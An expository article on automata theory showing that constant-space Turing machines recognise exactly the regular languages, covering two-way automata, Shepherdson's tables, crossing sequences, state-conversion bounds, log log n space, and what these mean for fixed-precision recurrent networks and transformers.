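# Regular Languages as Constant-Space Computation, and What This Implies for Neural Sequence Models with Fixed Memory

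## Languages, automata, memory and sequence models: the terms needed

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton, a machine with fixed, finite memory, can recognise in a single reading from left to right. Programmers describe regular languages with regular expressions, and theorists place them at the lowest level of computational power. The subject began in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a network of artificial neurons that behaved much like a finite automaton, and in 1956 Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky developed the idea into the modern theory, as Merrill (2021) recounts in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*. Researchers now ask which languages a neural network that processes text can recognise if its memory has a fixed size.

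### Strings, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1} or the vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model reads. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and the empty string, written ε, has none. A language is any set of strings over one alphabet, whether or not the strings mean anything. For example, the binary numerals divisible by five form a language. A machine recognises a language if it answers yes to every string in the set and no to every other string, whatever the length. The length condition matters because every finite set of strings is regular, since an automaton can have a separate state for each prefix of each string in the set. A cap on input length would therefore erase the theory's distinctions between languages.

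A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an input alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ (Erickson, 2025, *Finite-State Machines*). The machine begins in the start state and reads each symbol of the string once, from left to right. When it reads symbol a in state q, it moves to state δ(q, a). It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. It keeps only its current state from one symbol to the next.

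The standard small example has two states, s and t. The machine starts in s, and t is the only accepting state. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. On the string 1101 the machine moves to t, back to s, stays in s, and ends in t, so it accepts. It accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s, a language known as parity. If we rename s to 0 and t to 1, the transition function becomes δ(q, a) = (q + a) mod 2, and the state is the parity of the 1s read so far.

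Finite memory is also enough to test whether a binary number of any length is a multiple of five. Erickson's automaton for this has states 0 to 4 and the rule δ(q, a) = (2q + a) mod 5, because appending a bit to a binary numeral doubles its value and adds the bit. On 00101110110, the numeral for 374, the value of the prefix grows to 374 while the state never exceeds 4. The machine ends in state 4, the remainder when 374 is divided by 5, and rejects.

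A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several possible next states, or none, for the same state and symbol. It accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. An NFA can need far fewer states than a DFA for the same language. For example, to recognise the binary strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, an NFA can guess which 1 is the tenth from the end and check that exactly nine symbols follow, which takes eleven states. A DFA must keep track of the last ten symbols, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states. However, Michael Rabin and Dana Scott proved in 1959 that DFAs and NFAs recognise the same languages. A language is regular if a finite automaton of either kind recognises it, and REG is the class of all regular languages.

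### The work tape and the measure of space

The Turing machine is the usual general model of a computer. Michel (1992), in *A survey of space complexity*, builds it from a control unit with finitely many states, a read-only input tape, and a fixed number of work tapes that the machine can read and write. The input stands between two end markers, and a head scans it one cell at a time, moving left or right, so the machine can reread the input. At each step, a fixed table determines the new state, the symbols to write, and a move of at most one cell for each head from the current state and the symbols under the heads. A deterministic machine has at most one possible step in each situation, while a nondeterministic machine may have several and accepts if some sequence of steps ends in an accepting state.

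Space is the number of work-tape cells that the machine uses. For a function s, DSPACE(s(n)) is the class of languages that deterministic Turing machines recognise in O(s(n)) space on inputs of length n, and NSPACE(s(n)) is the same for nondeterministic machines. Constant factors don't affect these classes, because a machine with a larger work alphabet can pack a block of cells into one symbol. DSPACE(1) is the class of languages that a deterministic machine can recognise with a fixed number of cells, whatever the input length.

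The input does not count as space because the string itself has to be on the tape, so counting it would mean that no machine could use less than linear space (Trevisan, 2015, *Notes on Space-Bounded Complexity*). Parity, which needs one bit, would then count as using as much space as a problem that forces the machine to copy its whole input. *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 17* (2003), on the blog Computational Complexity, compares this setup to a computer on the internet, which can reach more pages than it can store.

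Writing down the position of the input head takes about log n bits, so many treatments consider only space bounds of log n or more. A constant-space machine cannot write this position down, but the position still determines the next symbol it reads, which raises the question of whether this gives the machine any extra power. The lecture notes in the University at Buffalo's *Time and Space Complexity Classes* identify the head's leftward movement as the part that complicates the proof about constant space. The simplest machine that raises this difficulty has no work tape, only a finite control and a head that moves both ways over the input. The University of Waterloo's *Sublogarithmic Space* calls it a two-way deterministic finite automaton, or 2DFA.

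### Distinguishable prefixes

Giving an automaton that recognizes a language proves that the language is regular, but proving that a language is not regular requires ruling out automata of every size. This can be done by comparing prefixes. Two strings x and y are distinguishable by a language L if some string z, possibly empty, puts exactly one of xz and yz in L. If a DFA reached the same state after x and y, it would also reach the same state after xz and yz. It would then accept both or reject both, which is wrong for one of them. Any DFA that recognizes L must therefore reach different states after distinguishable prefixes.

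Two prefixes belong to the same class if no continuation distinguishes them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, states that a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many of these classes, and that the number of classes equals the number of states in its smallest DFA. Poremba and Bun (2026) prove both directions in *Limitations of Finite Automata*. One direction combines the argument just given with the pigeonhole principle: if k prefixes are mutually distinguishable and a DFA has fewer than k states, two of the prefixes must lead to the same state. For the converse, they build a DFA whose states are the classes. Reading a symbol a takes the class of x to the class of xa. The choice of x within its class does not matter, because if a continuation z distinguished xa from ya, then az would distinguish x from y.

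Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, has two equivalence classes. A prefix with an odd number of 1s and a prefix with an even number are in different classes, because under the empty continuation the first is in the language and the second is not. Two prefixes of equal parity are in the same class, because any continuation puts both in the language or neither. The smallest DFA for parity therefore has two states.

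The language a^n b^n contains the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: ε, ab, aabb and so on. If i and j are different, appending b^i to the prefix a^i gives a string in the language, but appending it to a^j gives a string outside the language. The two prefixes are therefore in different classes. Since this holds for every pair of different prefixes a^i and a^j, there are infinitely many classes, so a^n b^n is not regular.

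A memory of m bits has at most 2^m configurations, so a machine that reads its input once and keeps m bits from symbol to symbol is a DFA with at most 2^m states. A language with k classes therefore needs at least log₂ k bits. Even a small memory has many configurations. By Erickson's count, a Rubik's cube has 519,024,039,293,878,272,000 configurations, just under 2^69, so nine bytes can store any one of them. But the number is finite, so every such machine fails on a^n b^n, and we can calculate a length by which it must fail. With 8 bits, the machine has at most 256 configurations, so at least two of the 257 prefixes from ε to a^256 lead to the same one, and the machine gives a wrong answer on some string of at most 512 symbols. Each further bit roughly doubles this bound.

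Williams (2020), in *Notes on Streaming Algorithms*, gives a general bound for this language of about log n bits on inputs of length up to n, and a binary counter achieves it up to a constant. Some other languages need far more memory. To recognise even-length palindromes in one pass, a machine has to distinguish all possible first halves, which takes n/2 bits for a binary string of length n.

The 2^m rule applies to machines that read their input in a single pass. A machine that can return to earlier parts of its input may correspond to a much larger DFA. For a nondeterministic machine that uses k cells, the University at Buffalo notes give a number of states that can be doubly exponential in k but does not depend on the length of the input.

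### Recurrent networks, transformers and precision

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, using additions, multiplications and a few fixed nonlinear functions. Training sets the constants in these calculations, called weights, which normally don't change afterward. To process text, the network first replaces each token with a vector.

Stanford's *RNNs and LSTMs* slides define a recurrent neural network (RNN) as any network whose connections contain a cycle, so that a unit's earlier output feeds back into its input. The simplest version keeps one state vector h and updates it once per token by the formula h_t = g(W h_{t−1} + U x_t), where x_t is the vector of the current token, W and U are weight matrices, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The formula and the length of h are the same at every step. This is nearly the definition of a DFA, with h as the state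 and the formula as the transition function, but h is not guaranteed to take only finitely many values. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a variant that carries a second vector alongside h, with learned gates that control what enters and leaves it.

The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call the standard architecture for large language models, has no such state vector. It works on all the tokens in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one step. Its central operation is attention. For each position, the network computes a score for every position it may attend to, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the vectors at those positions using these weights. In a left-to-right model, a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. Several layers of attention alternate with feedforward calculations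 on each position separately. A transformer can therefore use a distant token directly, whereas an RNN has only the information about it that remains in h. A token outside the window has no effect, so if the text is longer than the window, some procedure outside the model has to select what goes in.

How much a vector can store depends on numerical precision. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) defines fixed precision to mean that every weight and intermediate result belongs to one finite set of values, that fixed rules round the result of each operation to a value in that set, and that neither the set nor the rules depend on input length. If the set has p values, a vector of d numbers can take at most p^d different values. Theorists do not always assume fixed precision. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) distinguishes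 it from polynomial precision, where the number of bits may grow as a power of the input length, and from unbounded precision, which it assumes for its own results. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) lets the bits per number grow in proportion to log n.

The choice of precision greatly affects what an RNN can compute. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1992 that an RNN with unlimited precision and running time can simulate any Turing machine by storing the entire tape in the digits of a few numbers. Merrill comments that hardware rules this out in practice. A theorem about RNNs or transformers can therefore be true of the idealised network but false of one running on a chip, so the precision it assumes is worth checking before drawing conclusions from it.

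Language models generate text autoregressively, predicting output tokens one by one from the prior context (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *The Transformer*). At each step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the program appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so it can use generated text to store intermediate results for as long as that text stays in the window. To get a yes-or-no answer about a string, one can read a designated token or apply a fixed threshold to the model's final output.

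The central theorem is DSPACE(1) = NSPACE(1) = REG, which means that Turing machines whose work tape does not grow with the input recognise exactly the regular languages, whether they are deterministic or nondeterministic. A trained network has a fixed number of weights, a fixed precision and, if it is a transformer, a fixed window. Whether this makes it a constant-space machine, unable to recognise even a^n b^n at every length, depends on which parts of the system count as the work tape and which as the read-only input. Even if it is a constant-space machine, its architecture may not be able to recognise every regular language. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), fixed-precision RNNs can recognise every regular language, but fixed-precision transformers cannot.

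## Why constant memory gives exactly the regular languages

The equation DSPACE(1) = NSPACE(1) = REG follows from three inclusions: every regular language is in DSPACE(1), every language in DSPACE(1) is in NSPACE(1), and every language in NSPACE(1) is regular. Proving the first requires only a small change to a DFA. The second is immediate because a deterministic machine is a nondeterministic machine that never has more than one choice. The third is much harder to prove because the input head can move left.

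### Moving the work tape into the states

A Turing machine can simulate a DFA by using the same states and transitions, moving its input head one cell to the right at every step, and accepting at the right end marker if the current state is accepting. This machine never uses its work tape, so recognizing a regular language requires no work cells.

In the other direction, suppose a Turing machine uses at most s cells of its work tape, however long the input is. Between two steps, its condition consists of its control state, the work head position, the contents of the s cells and the input head position. Without the input head position, there are |Q| · s · |Γ|^s possible combinations, where |Q| is the number of control states and |Γ| is the number of symbols the machine can write. For example, a machine with 5 states, 3 tape symbols and 4 cells has 5 × 4 × 3^4 = 1,620 combinations.

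A second machine, with one state for each combination of state, work-head position and tape contents, can simulate the first without a work tape. Suppose the first machine is in state q, its work head is on the second of four cells, and the cells contain 0110. If its next step is to write 0, move the work head right and enter state p, the second machine goes from state (q, 2, 0110) to state (p, 3, 0010) and moves its input head the same way. If the first machine is nondeterministic, each of its choices becomes a choice of the second. The second machine omits any step that would move the work head past the fourth cell, but it still accepts the same strings as long as every string the first machine accepts has an accepting run within the four cells.

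The University of Waterloo notes give this construction for deterministic machines. It produces a two-way automaton, which is a 2DFA if the original machine was deterministic and a 2NFA otherwise. The remaining step is to remove the automaton's leftward moves.

### Shepherdson's tables

Michael Rabin and Dana Scott were the first to remove the leftward moves. Their 1959 paper, *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, considers what they called a Z-motion, in which the head moves right to a square y, turns back, and then turns again and returns to y. The state in which it returns depends only on the state in which it first reached y and on the symbols in between. A modified machine can therefore switch directly from the first state to the second without leaving y. On any accepted input, the original machine passes through each square at most as many times as it has states, so a bounded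 number of such modifications removes every Z-motion. Rabin and Scott only sketched this proof, because John Shepherdson had meanwhile sent them another, which they called "very elegant". Shepherdson's proof, published in the same journal, is short and direct and avoids eliminating loops step by step.

The left and right end markers are ⊢ and ⊣. By convention here, a two-way automaton accepts by stepping off ⊣ in an accepting state f, and it rejects if it gets stuck or runs forever. To fit this convention, a machine that accepts in the middle of the tape needs one extra state, which carries the head to the right end.

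Let the automaton have n states, and let x be a prefix of the input, together with ⊢. Once the head has moved beyond x, the symbols of x can affect the run only if the head goes back to them. It then enters x at its last symbol, in some state q, and it either comes out again on the right in some state or never comes out. The input is read-only, so entering x in state q has the same result every time. All that the rest of the run can learn about x therefore fits into a table T_x with the following entries:

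- T_x(start) is the state in which the head first leaves x on the right, if the automaton begins on ⊢ in its start state.
- T_x(q), for each of the n states q, is the state in which the head leaves x on the right after entering its last symbol in state q.

An entry is "none" if the head never leaves x, because it gets stuck there or loops forever. The table has n + 1 entries, each with n + 1 possible values, so there are at most (n + 1)^(n + 1) tables, however long x is.

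If two prefixes x and y have the same table, T_x = T_y, then for every continuation z the automaton accepts both xz and yz or rejects both. The head arrives at z in the same state in both runs, and it makes the same moves as long as it stays on z. Each time it goes back into the prefix, it enters in the same state in both runs, and it either comes out in the same state in both or comes out in neither. Since no continuation distinguishes x from y, the language has at most (n + 1)^(n + 1) classes of prefixes, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem it is regular.

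We can also construct the DFA directly, with the tables as its states, because T_x and the next symbol a determine T_xa. To find T_xa(q), we start with the head on a in state q. If the automaton moves right, the entry is the state it enters. If it moves left in state p, we look up T_x(p). If T_x(p) is "none", so is the entry. Otherwise, T_x(p) is the state in which the head returns to a, and we continue from there. If a state repeats on a, the automaton is in a loop and the entry is "none". We find T_xa(start) the same way, beginning on a in state T_x(start). At the end of the input, the DFA applies the rule once more to ⊣ and accepts if the head leaves in state f.

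Tables of this kind exist for any stretch of the input. *A Factor-Two Lower Bound for Complementing Two-Way Deterministic Finite Automata* (Arif, 2026) uses tables for a block in the middle, which record what happens when the head enters from either side. An automaton with m states has at most (2m + 1)^(2m) such tables, and the tables of two neighbouring blocks determine the table of the combined block.

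### A four-state example

The binary strings whose second symbol from the end is 1 form a regular language, and a 2DFA with four states can recognise it by walking to the end and stepping back. In state s, the head moves right across the whole input until it reaches ⊣, where it turns back and the machine enters state p. In state p, the head moves one more cell left and the machine enters state r, where it reads the second symbol from the end. If that symbol is 1, the machine enters state f and moves right until the head leaves the tape past ⊣, and it accepts. The machine has no transition from r on 0 or ⊢, or from p on ⊢, so in those cases it gets stuck and rejects.

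The entries for start, s and f are the same for every prefix. The head leaves in state s for the first two and in state f for the third. Only the entries for p and r vary, and together they take four combinations.

| Prefix | T(p) | T(r) |
|---|---|---|
| empty, or 0, or ending in 00 | none | none |
| 1, or ending in 01 | none | f |
| ending in 11 | f | f |
| ending in 10 | f | none |

An automaton with four states can have up to 5^5 = 3,125 tables, but this one has only four. When the automaton reads a new symbol, the new T(r) is f if the symbol is 1 and "none" if it is 0. The new T(p) is the old T(r), since p moves one cell left and becomes r. The table therefore records the last two symbols, which is what a one-way automaton for this language has to remember. On the input 0110, the pair (T(p), T(r)) starts as (none, none), stays the same after the first 0, and then becomes (none, f), (f,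 f) and (f, none). At ⊣ the head turns back in state p, and since T(p) = f, the DFA accepts.

The same design takes twelve states for the language from the previous section, in which the tenth symbol from the end must be a 1. One state sweeps right, ten count back and one accepts. The smallest DFA for this language has 1,024 states.

We can change the example so that the machine never gets stuck. When r finds a 0 or ⊢, or p finds ⊢, the machine returns to state s, moves right and starts again. On a string whose second symbol from the end is a 0, it runs back and forth at the end of the tape forever. In the tables, every "none" becomes s. The head arrives at ⊣ in state s, turns back in state p and, according to the table, returns to ⊣ in state s. State s has now occurred twice on the same cell, so the DFA rejects.

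### Nondeterministic machines

A 2NFA that enters a prefix x in state q may leave it in several different states, depending on its choices, so a relation R_x replaces the function T_x. R_x contains the pair (q, p) if some run that enters x at its last symbol in state q leaves it on the right in state p. Pairs for the start are defined the same way. R_x needs no value for "none", because a state with no way out has no pairs.

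The relation for xa again depends only on R_x and a. This can be seen from a graph whose points are the n states, each standing for the head being on a in that state. The graph has an arrow from q to q′ if the automaton can move left from a in state q, entering x in some state p, and R_x contains (p, q′). If the head starts on a in state q, it can leave xa on the right in exactly the states it can enter by a rightward move from some point reachable from q. Runs that circle in this graph for ever don't affect the result, since they never leave xa and the automaton accepts if any run succeeds. There are n(n + 1) possible pairs, so there are at most 2^(n(n + 1)) relations, and a DFA with these relations as its states recognises the language of the 2NFA.

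This completes the proof: a nondeterministic machine with constant space can be converted to a 2NFA and then to a DFA, so its language is regular. The number of states in the 2NFA is exponential in the number of work cells, and the number in the DFA can be exponential in that. For the deterministic machine with 1,620 combinations, the bound on the number of tables is 1,621^1,621, which has about 5,200 digits.

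The argument also relies on the machine having only one head on a read-only input tape. With two heads, what happens when one enters x can depend on the other's position, and no finite table covers all the possibilities. A two-headed automaton recognises a^n b^n by checking that all the a's come first, placing one head on the first a and the other on the first b, and moving them in step. Rabin and Scott found that the argument fails similarly for automata that read two tapes. When the heads can move both ways, such automata define sets that no one-way version can define, and no algorithm can tell whether a given one accepts anything.

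*Polynomial Complementation of Nondeterministic Two-Way Finite Automata by 1-Limited Automata*, by Guillon, Prigioniero and Taheri (2025), concerns machines that may overwrite each input cell, but only on their first visit to it. These machines still recognise only regular languages. Every cell in a prefix has its final contents by the time the head first moves beyond that prefix, so from then on a table describes the prefix as before.

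### Crossing sequences and Vardi's sets

A second way to remove the leftward moves is to look at the boundaries between cells. The crossing sequence of a run at a boundary is the list of states in which the head crosses it, in order. The crossings alternate between right and left, starting with right. In the four-state example on the input 0110, the head crosses the boundary before the last symbol three times, arriving in state s, then r, then f. At the boundary after the last symbol, the sequence is s, p, f.

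In an accepting run of a deterministic machine, no state can occur twice in the same direction at one boundary, because the machine would then be in a loop. A nondeterministic machine may repeat itself and still accept, but cutting out the repeated part leaves a shorter accepting run. Every accepted string therefore has an accepting run with at most n rightward and n − 1 leftward crossings at each boundary. This leaves finitely many possible crossing sequences, on the order of n^(2n), which a one-way NFA can use as its states. The NFA guesses the sequence at each boundary and checks it against the previous one, using the symbol between them. For the last 0 of 0110, the check succeeds because the machine can enter from the left in s and leave to the right in s, return from the right in p and leave to the left in r, then enter from the left in f and leave to the right in f. Rabin and Scott's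 subset construction then turns this NFA into a DFA that tracks the set of states the NFA could be in.

Unlike Shepherdson's tables, a crossing sequence depends on the whole input, including the part the NFA has not yet read, so the NFA has to guess it. If two boundaries in an accepted string have the same crossing sequence, the machine still accepts the string after the symbols between them are deleted. Katz (2007), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, uses a version of this argument in which the crossing sequence also includes the contents of the work tape to show that memory growing more slowly than log log n recognizes no more languages than constant memory.

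Moshe Vardi's *A note on the reduction of two-way automata to one-way automata* (1989) gives a shorter proof that covers the nondeterministic case directly. Hulden (2015), in *From Two-Way to One-Way Finite Automata*, describes it as a subset construction for the complement, the set of strings that the 2NFA rejects. To show that a 2NFA rejects a string, the proof assigns a set of states to each cell, subject to three conditions. The set at ⊢ must contain the start state. If the automaton can move from a state in one cell's set to a neighbouring cell in state p, then p must be in the neighbour's set. No state in the last cell's set may allow a move off the right end into f. Sets that meet these conditions contain every state that the automaton can reach at each cell, so it cannot accept. Conversely, if the automaton rejects, the sets of states that it can reach at each cell meet the conditions.

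In the four-state example, the sets for the string 0100 are {s, r} at the second-to-last symbol, {s, p} at the last symbol, and {s} at every other cell. An NFA can guess the sets from left to right and check the conditions while remembering two neighbouring sets, for which there are at most 4^n possible pairs. The rejected strings therefore form a regular language. Converting the NFA to a DFA and swapping its accepting and non-accepting states gives a DFA for the accepted strings.

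### Machines that never halt, and Savitch's theorem

Some definitions of DSPACE require a machine to halt on every input, and others count running forever as rejection. For constant space, both definitions give REG, because the DFA built from the tables halts after one pass even if the original machine runs forever.

Loops matter more if we want to keep the automaton two-way. A one-way DFA always finishes, so swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives an automaton for the complement. Arif points out that this fails for a 2DFA that rejects by looping, because the swapped machine still loops where it should accept. Michael Sipser got around this in 1980 by running the machine backwards from its accepting configuration. Each configuration of a deterministic machine has only one successor, so the configurations that lead to acceptance form a finite tree rooted at the accepting one. A 2DFA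 can search the whole tree for the starting configuration, and this search ends even where the original machine would loop.

Given an n-state 2DFA, Sipser's method builds a 2DFA for the complement with on the order of n² states. Viliam Geffert, Carlo Mereghetti and Giovanni Pighizzini reduced this to 4n in 2007. Arif, who developed the proof with OpenAI's Codex, shows that for every n ≥ 22, an n-state 2DFA can recognise a language over three letters whose complement needs exactly 2n states. The smallest constant c for which cn states always suffice is therefore between two and four.

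Savitch's theorem places NSPACE(s(n)) inside DSPACE(s(n)²) when s(n) is at least log n. We can't set s(n) = 1 to get NSPACE(1) = DSPACE(1) and skip half of the proof, because Savitch's proof needs that lower bound. To find out whether a nondeterministic machine can get from one configuration to another in 2^k steps, the deterministic machine tries every possible halfway point and tests each half in the same way, storing one configuration for every level of the recursion. A configuration includes the position of the input head, which takes log n bits. A constant-space machine has about n configurations, up to a constant factor, so there are about log n levels. Savitch's method therefore needs (log n)² space to simulate a constant-space machine, which is more than constant. The relations R_x avoid this problem because they never record the position of the head.

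### What each conversion costs in states

2NFAs, 2DFAs, NFAs and DFAs recognise the same languages but can need very different numbers of states. For most conversions between them, *Removing Bidirectionality from Nondeterministic Finite Automata* (Kapoutsis, 2005) gives the number of states that is always enough and sometimes necessary when the original automaton has n states. In these counts, an automaton can reject by having no transition, so the number for converting an NFA to a DFA is 2^n − 1 rather than 2^n.

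| Conversion | States in the worst case | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFA to DFA | 2^n − 1 | 15 | 1,023 |
| 2DFA or 2NFA to NFA | C(2n, n + 1) | 56 | 167,960 |
| 2DFA to DFA | n(n^n − (n − 1)^n) | 700 | 65,132,155,990 |
| 2NFA to DFA | Σ C(n, i) C(n, j) (2^i − 1)^j, for i and j from 0 to n − 1 | 7,891 | about 2.4 × 10^26 |

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. Conversions in the other direction, from a weaker type of automaton to a stronger one, need at most n states.

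A closer count of Shepherdson's tables gives the figure for 2DFAs. Suppose the head first leaves x in state q. If it re-enters x and leaves in state q again, the automaton is in a loop, so for acceptance the entry q is equivalent to "none". Each of the n entries for re-entry therefore has only n values that matter. At least one entry must be q, because the head was on the last symbol of x in some state just before it first left, and re-entering in that state makes it leave immediately in q. There are n^n ways to fill in the entries, (n − 1)^n of them leave out q, and q can be any of the n states, which gives n(n^n − (n − 1)^n).

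Successive proofs lowered the upper bound on the number of states an NFA needs to simulate an n-state 2NFA. According to Kapoutsis, Shepherdson's proof implied a bound of n · 2^(n²), which is about 10^31 for n = 10. Crossing sequences gave about n^(2n), a refinement of Shepherdson's method gave n(n + 1)^n, and Jean-Camille Birget reached 8^n + 2, which is about a billion for n = 10.

Kapoutsis arrived at C(2n, n + 1) by discarding the order of the states in each crossing sequence. At each boundary, the NFA guesses only the set R of states that occur in rightward crossings and the set L of those in leftward crossings. An accepting run crosses each boundary to the right once more than to the left, so R has one more state than L, and there are C(2n, n + 1) such pairs. The hard part is proving that the order is unnecessary. Whenever the guessed pairs fit together along the input, some accepting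 run exists, even if it visits the states in a different order.

To show that no NFA can do better in general, Kapoutsis constructed a 2DFA that stops as soon as it reaches an end of the tape. Any equivalent NFA still needs the full number of states. Most of the 2DFA's alphabet consists of functions on the n states, so the number of letters grows very quickly with n. The conversion takes fewer states when the alphabet is small. *Simulating Two-Way Nondeterministic Finite Automata over Small Alphabets by One-Way Nondeterministic Automata* (2025) gives a bound that grows like 3^n/√n times the number of letters, compared with 4^n/√n in general.

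### Does nondeterminism save states in two-way automata?

The table has no row for converting an NFA or a 2NFA into a 2DFA. In 1978 William Sakoda and Michael Sipser asked whether this conversion is possible with only a polynomial increase in the number of states, and conjectured that it is not. The known upper bounds were exponential, and in 2005 Kapoutsis called the question wide open. It was still open when Guillon and colleagues wrote. A better conversion exists for single-letter alphabets. Yamakami (2026), in *How Can Size, Ceiling, and Time Bounds Affect the Complexity of Nonuniform Automata Families?*, says it takes n^(O(log n)) states, which is more than polynomial and less than exponential.

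The standard test case is one-way liveness. Each input symbol is a drawing of two columns of n points, with arrows from some points on the left to some on the right. The symbols are joined end to end into one long diagram, and the problem is to decide whether a path leads from the first column to the last. An NFA with n states solves this by guessing the path and remembering only the current point. A DFA can keep track of the set of all points it could have reached, which takes exponentially many states. A 2DFA can go back and try another path, but with few states it can't record which paths it has tried.

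OpenAI answered Sakoda and Sipser's question in a September 2026 preprint, *An exponential two-way deterministic state lower bound for one-way liveness*, which Arif cites. NFAs with n states solve one-way liveness, but 2DFAs need exponentially many, so no polynomial conversion to 2DFAs exists, even for NFAs that never move left. The preprint is in the online repository of 722 mathematical manuscripts whose release Lance Fortnow described on October 7 in *Open No More* (2026).

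A second OpenAI preprint in the repository, *An exponential state lower bound for two-way nondeterministic complementation*, leads to the same answer by a different argument, which Guillon and colleagues had pointed out. If every 2NFA had an equivalent 2DFA of polynomial size, one could complement that 2DFA using at most four times as many states, which would give a polynomial-size 2NFA for the complement. An exponential lower bound for complementing 2NFAs therefore rules out a polynomial conversion to 2DFAs.

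A machine with n states needs log₂ n bits of memory. If a nondeterministic machine has n states and the equivalent deterministic machine needs exponentially many, the first uses log₂ n bits and the second uses a number of bits that grows like a power of n. Nondeterminism adds no languages at constant space, but for some languages a deterministic machine needs exponentially more memory than a nondeterministic one, even if both can re-read their input.

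Complexity theorists also took an interest in the question because it is linked to whether L equals NL, a major problem in complexity theory. L and NL are the classes of languages that deterministic and nondeterministic machines, respectively, recognise in logarithmic space. In 1977, Piotr Berman and Andrzej Lingas connected this problem with the number of states needed to convert 2NFAs into 2DFAs. According to Yamakami, the correspondence holds for automata whose inputs have length at most polynomial in n, and it involves a small amount of extra information that depends only on the input length. A lower bound for inputs of unrestricted length therefore does not by itself separate L from NL.

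## How the result changes with slightly more memory or with random choices

If a machine can re-read its input, memory that grows more slowly than log log n is no better than constant memory. Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved this in 1965. Ranjan, Chang and Hartmanis (1989) state in *Space Bounded Computations* that if a machine recognises a non-regular language in space s(n), then s(n) is at least some fixed positive multiple of log log n for infinitely many n. With logarithms to base 2, log log n is 5 for an input of about four billion symbols and reaches 6 only at 2^64 symbols.

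### Nothing between constant and log log n

A machine either stays under a fixed number of work cells on all inputs or needs at least about log log n of them on infinitely many. Suppose a deterministic machine has no fixed limit, so for every m there is a shortest input x, of length n, that makes it use m cells. At each boundary between input cells, we record the crossing sequence, with each entry now giving the control state, the contents of the work tape and the position of the work head. We stop recording when the machine first reaches its m-th work cell.

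With m cells, the count from the constant-space proof gives at most t = |Q| · m · |Γ|^m different entries. As before, a machine that isn't in a loop never crosses a boundary twice in the same direction with the same entry, so each sequence has at most 2t entries and there are at most (t + 1)^(2t) sequences.

Suppose that three boundaries have the same sequence. Two stretches of input lie between them. When the machine reaches its m-th cell, its input head is outside at least one of these stretches, and we delete that one. Whenever the head crosses the place where the two remaining parts meet, the machine is in a condition that also occurred at the other edge of the deleted stretch, so the run on each part continues as before. The machine still reaches its m-th cell, but on a shorter input, which contradicts the choice of x. Therefore at most two boundaries can share a sequence, and n is less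 than 2(t + 1)^(2t).

Since t is exponential in m, this bound on n is doubly exponential in m, so m must be at least a constant times log log n. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than that, it must have a fixed limit, so the machine's language is regular. The University of Waterloo notes use the same kind of deletion. The bound is very loose for any particular machine. In the earlier example with four cells and 1,620 combinations, the shortest input that forces the machine to use its fourth cell could be so long that its length is a number with about 10,400 digits.

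The threshold is the same for nondeterministic machines that re-read their input, as Maris Alberts stated in *Space complexity of alternating Turing machines* (1985). It is harder to determine whether nondeterministic machines recognise more languages than deterministic ones at the threshold itself. Ranjan and colleagues prove that if both kinds of machine recognise the same languages in log log n space, they also do so in log n space, which would mean L = NL. The proof lengthens each input x to a length n of about 2^|x| symbols, so log |x| cells are about log log n cells.

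### The binary counter language

Some non-regular languages need only log log n space. One consists of the strings bin(0)#bin(1)#…#bin(k), where bin(i) is the binary numeral for i. For k = 4 the string is 0#1#10#11#100. Let P_i be the string in the language that ends with bin(i). Appending #bin(i + 1) to P_i gives a string in the language, but appending it to any other P_j gives a string outside it. The prefixes P_0, P_1, P_2, … therefore all belong to different classes, so the language is not regular.

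A two-way machine can check that each block is one more than the block before it. It compares the two bit by bit from the right, as in adding by hand, and starts with a carry of 1. To check position j, it goes to the right end of the first block, counts j places back and reads the bit there, then does the same in the second block. The second bit must be 1 if exactly one of the first bit and the carry is 1, and 0 otherwise. The carry stays 1 only if the first bit was also 1. If the first block is 11, for example, the two rightmost bits of the second block must be 0, and the carry is still 1 when the first block runs out. The second block must then have exactly one more bit, a 1, which makes it 100.

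The machine stores the position j, a second counter for walking back j places, and the carry. It doesn't store the numeral, or the number of the pair it is checking, which is determined by the location of its input head. A block in a correct string has at most about log n bits, so a position inside a block takes about log log n bits to store. For example, counting from 0 to 1,000,000 takes 19,951,446 symbols, but the longest block has 20 bits, so five bits are enough for each counter.

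The space bound also has to hold for strings outside the language, which might contain very long blocks. The machine checks the pairs from left to right and stops at the first error. When it reaches bin(i), it has already checked more than i symbols, so storing a position inside bin(i) still takes only about log log n bits. If the next block is more than one bit longer than it should be, the machine rejects without counting any further.

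### Why a^n b^n still takes log n

A machine that re-reads its input still needs memory proportional to log n to recognise a^n b^n. Ranjan and colleagues explain why. If memory grows more slowly than log n, then for large n the machine has fewer than n combinations of control state and work-tape condition. When its head crosses the n b's of a^n b^n, some combination must recur, and from then on the machine repeats a cycle of fewer than n symbols. The length of that cycle divides n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n, so if we add n! more b's, the machine reaches the end of them in the same combination as before. If it accepts a^n b^n, it therefore also accepts a^n b^(n + n!), which is not in the language.

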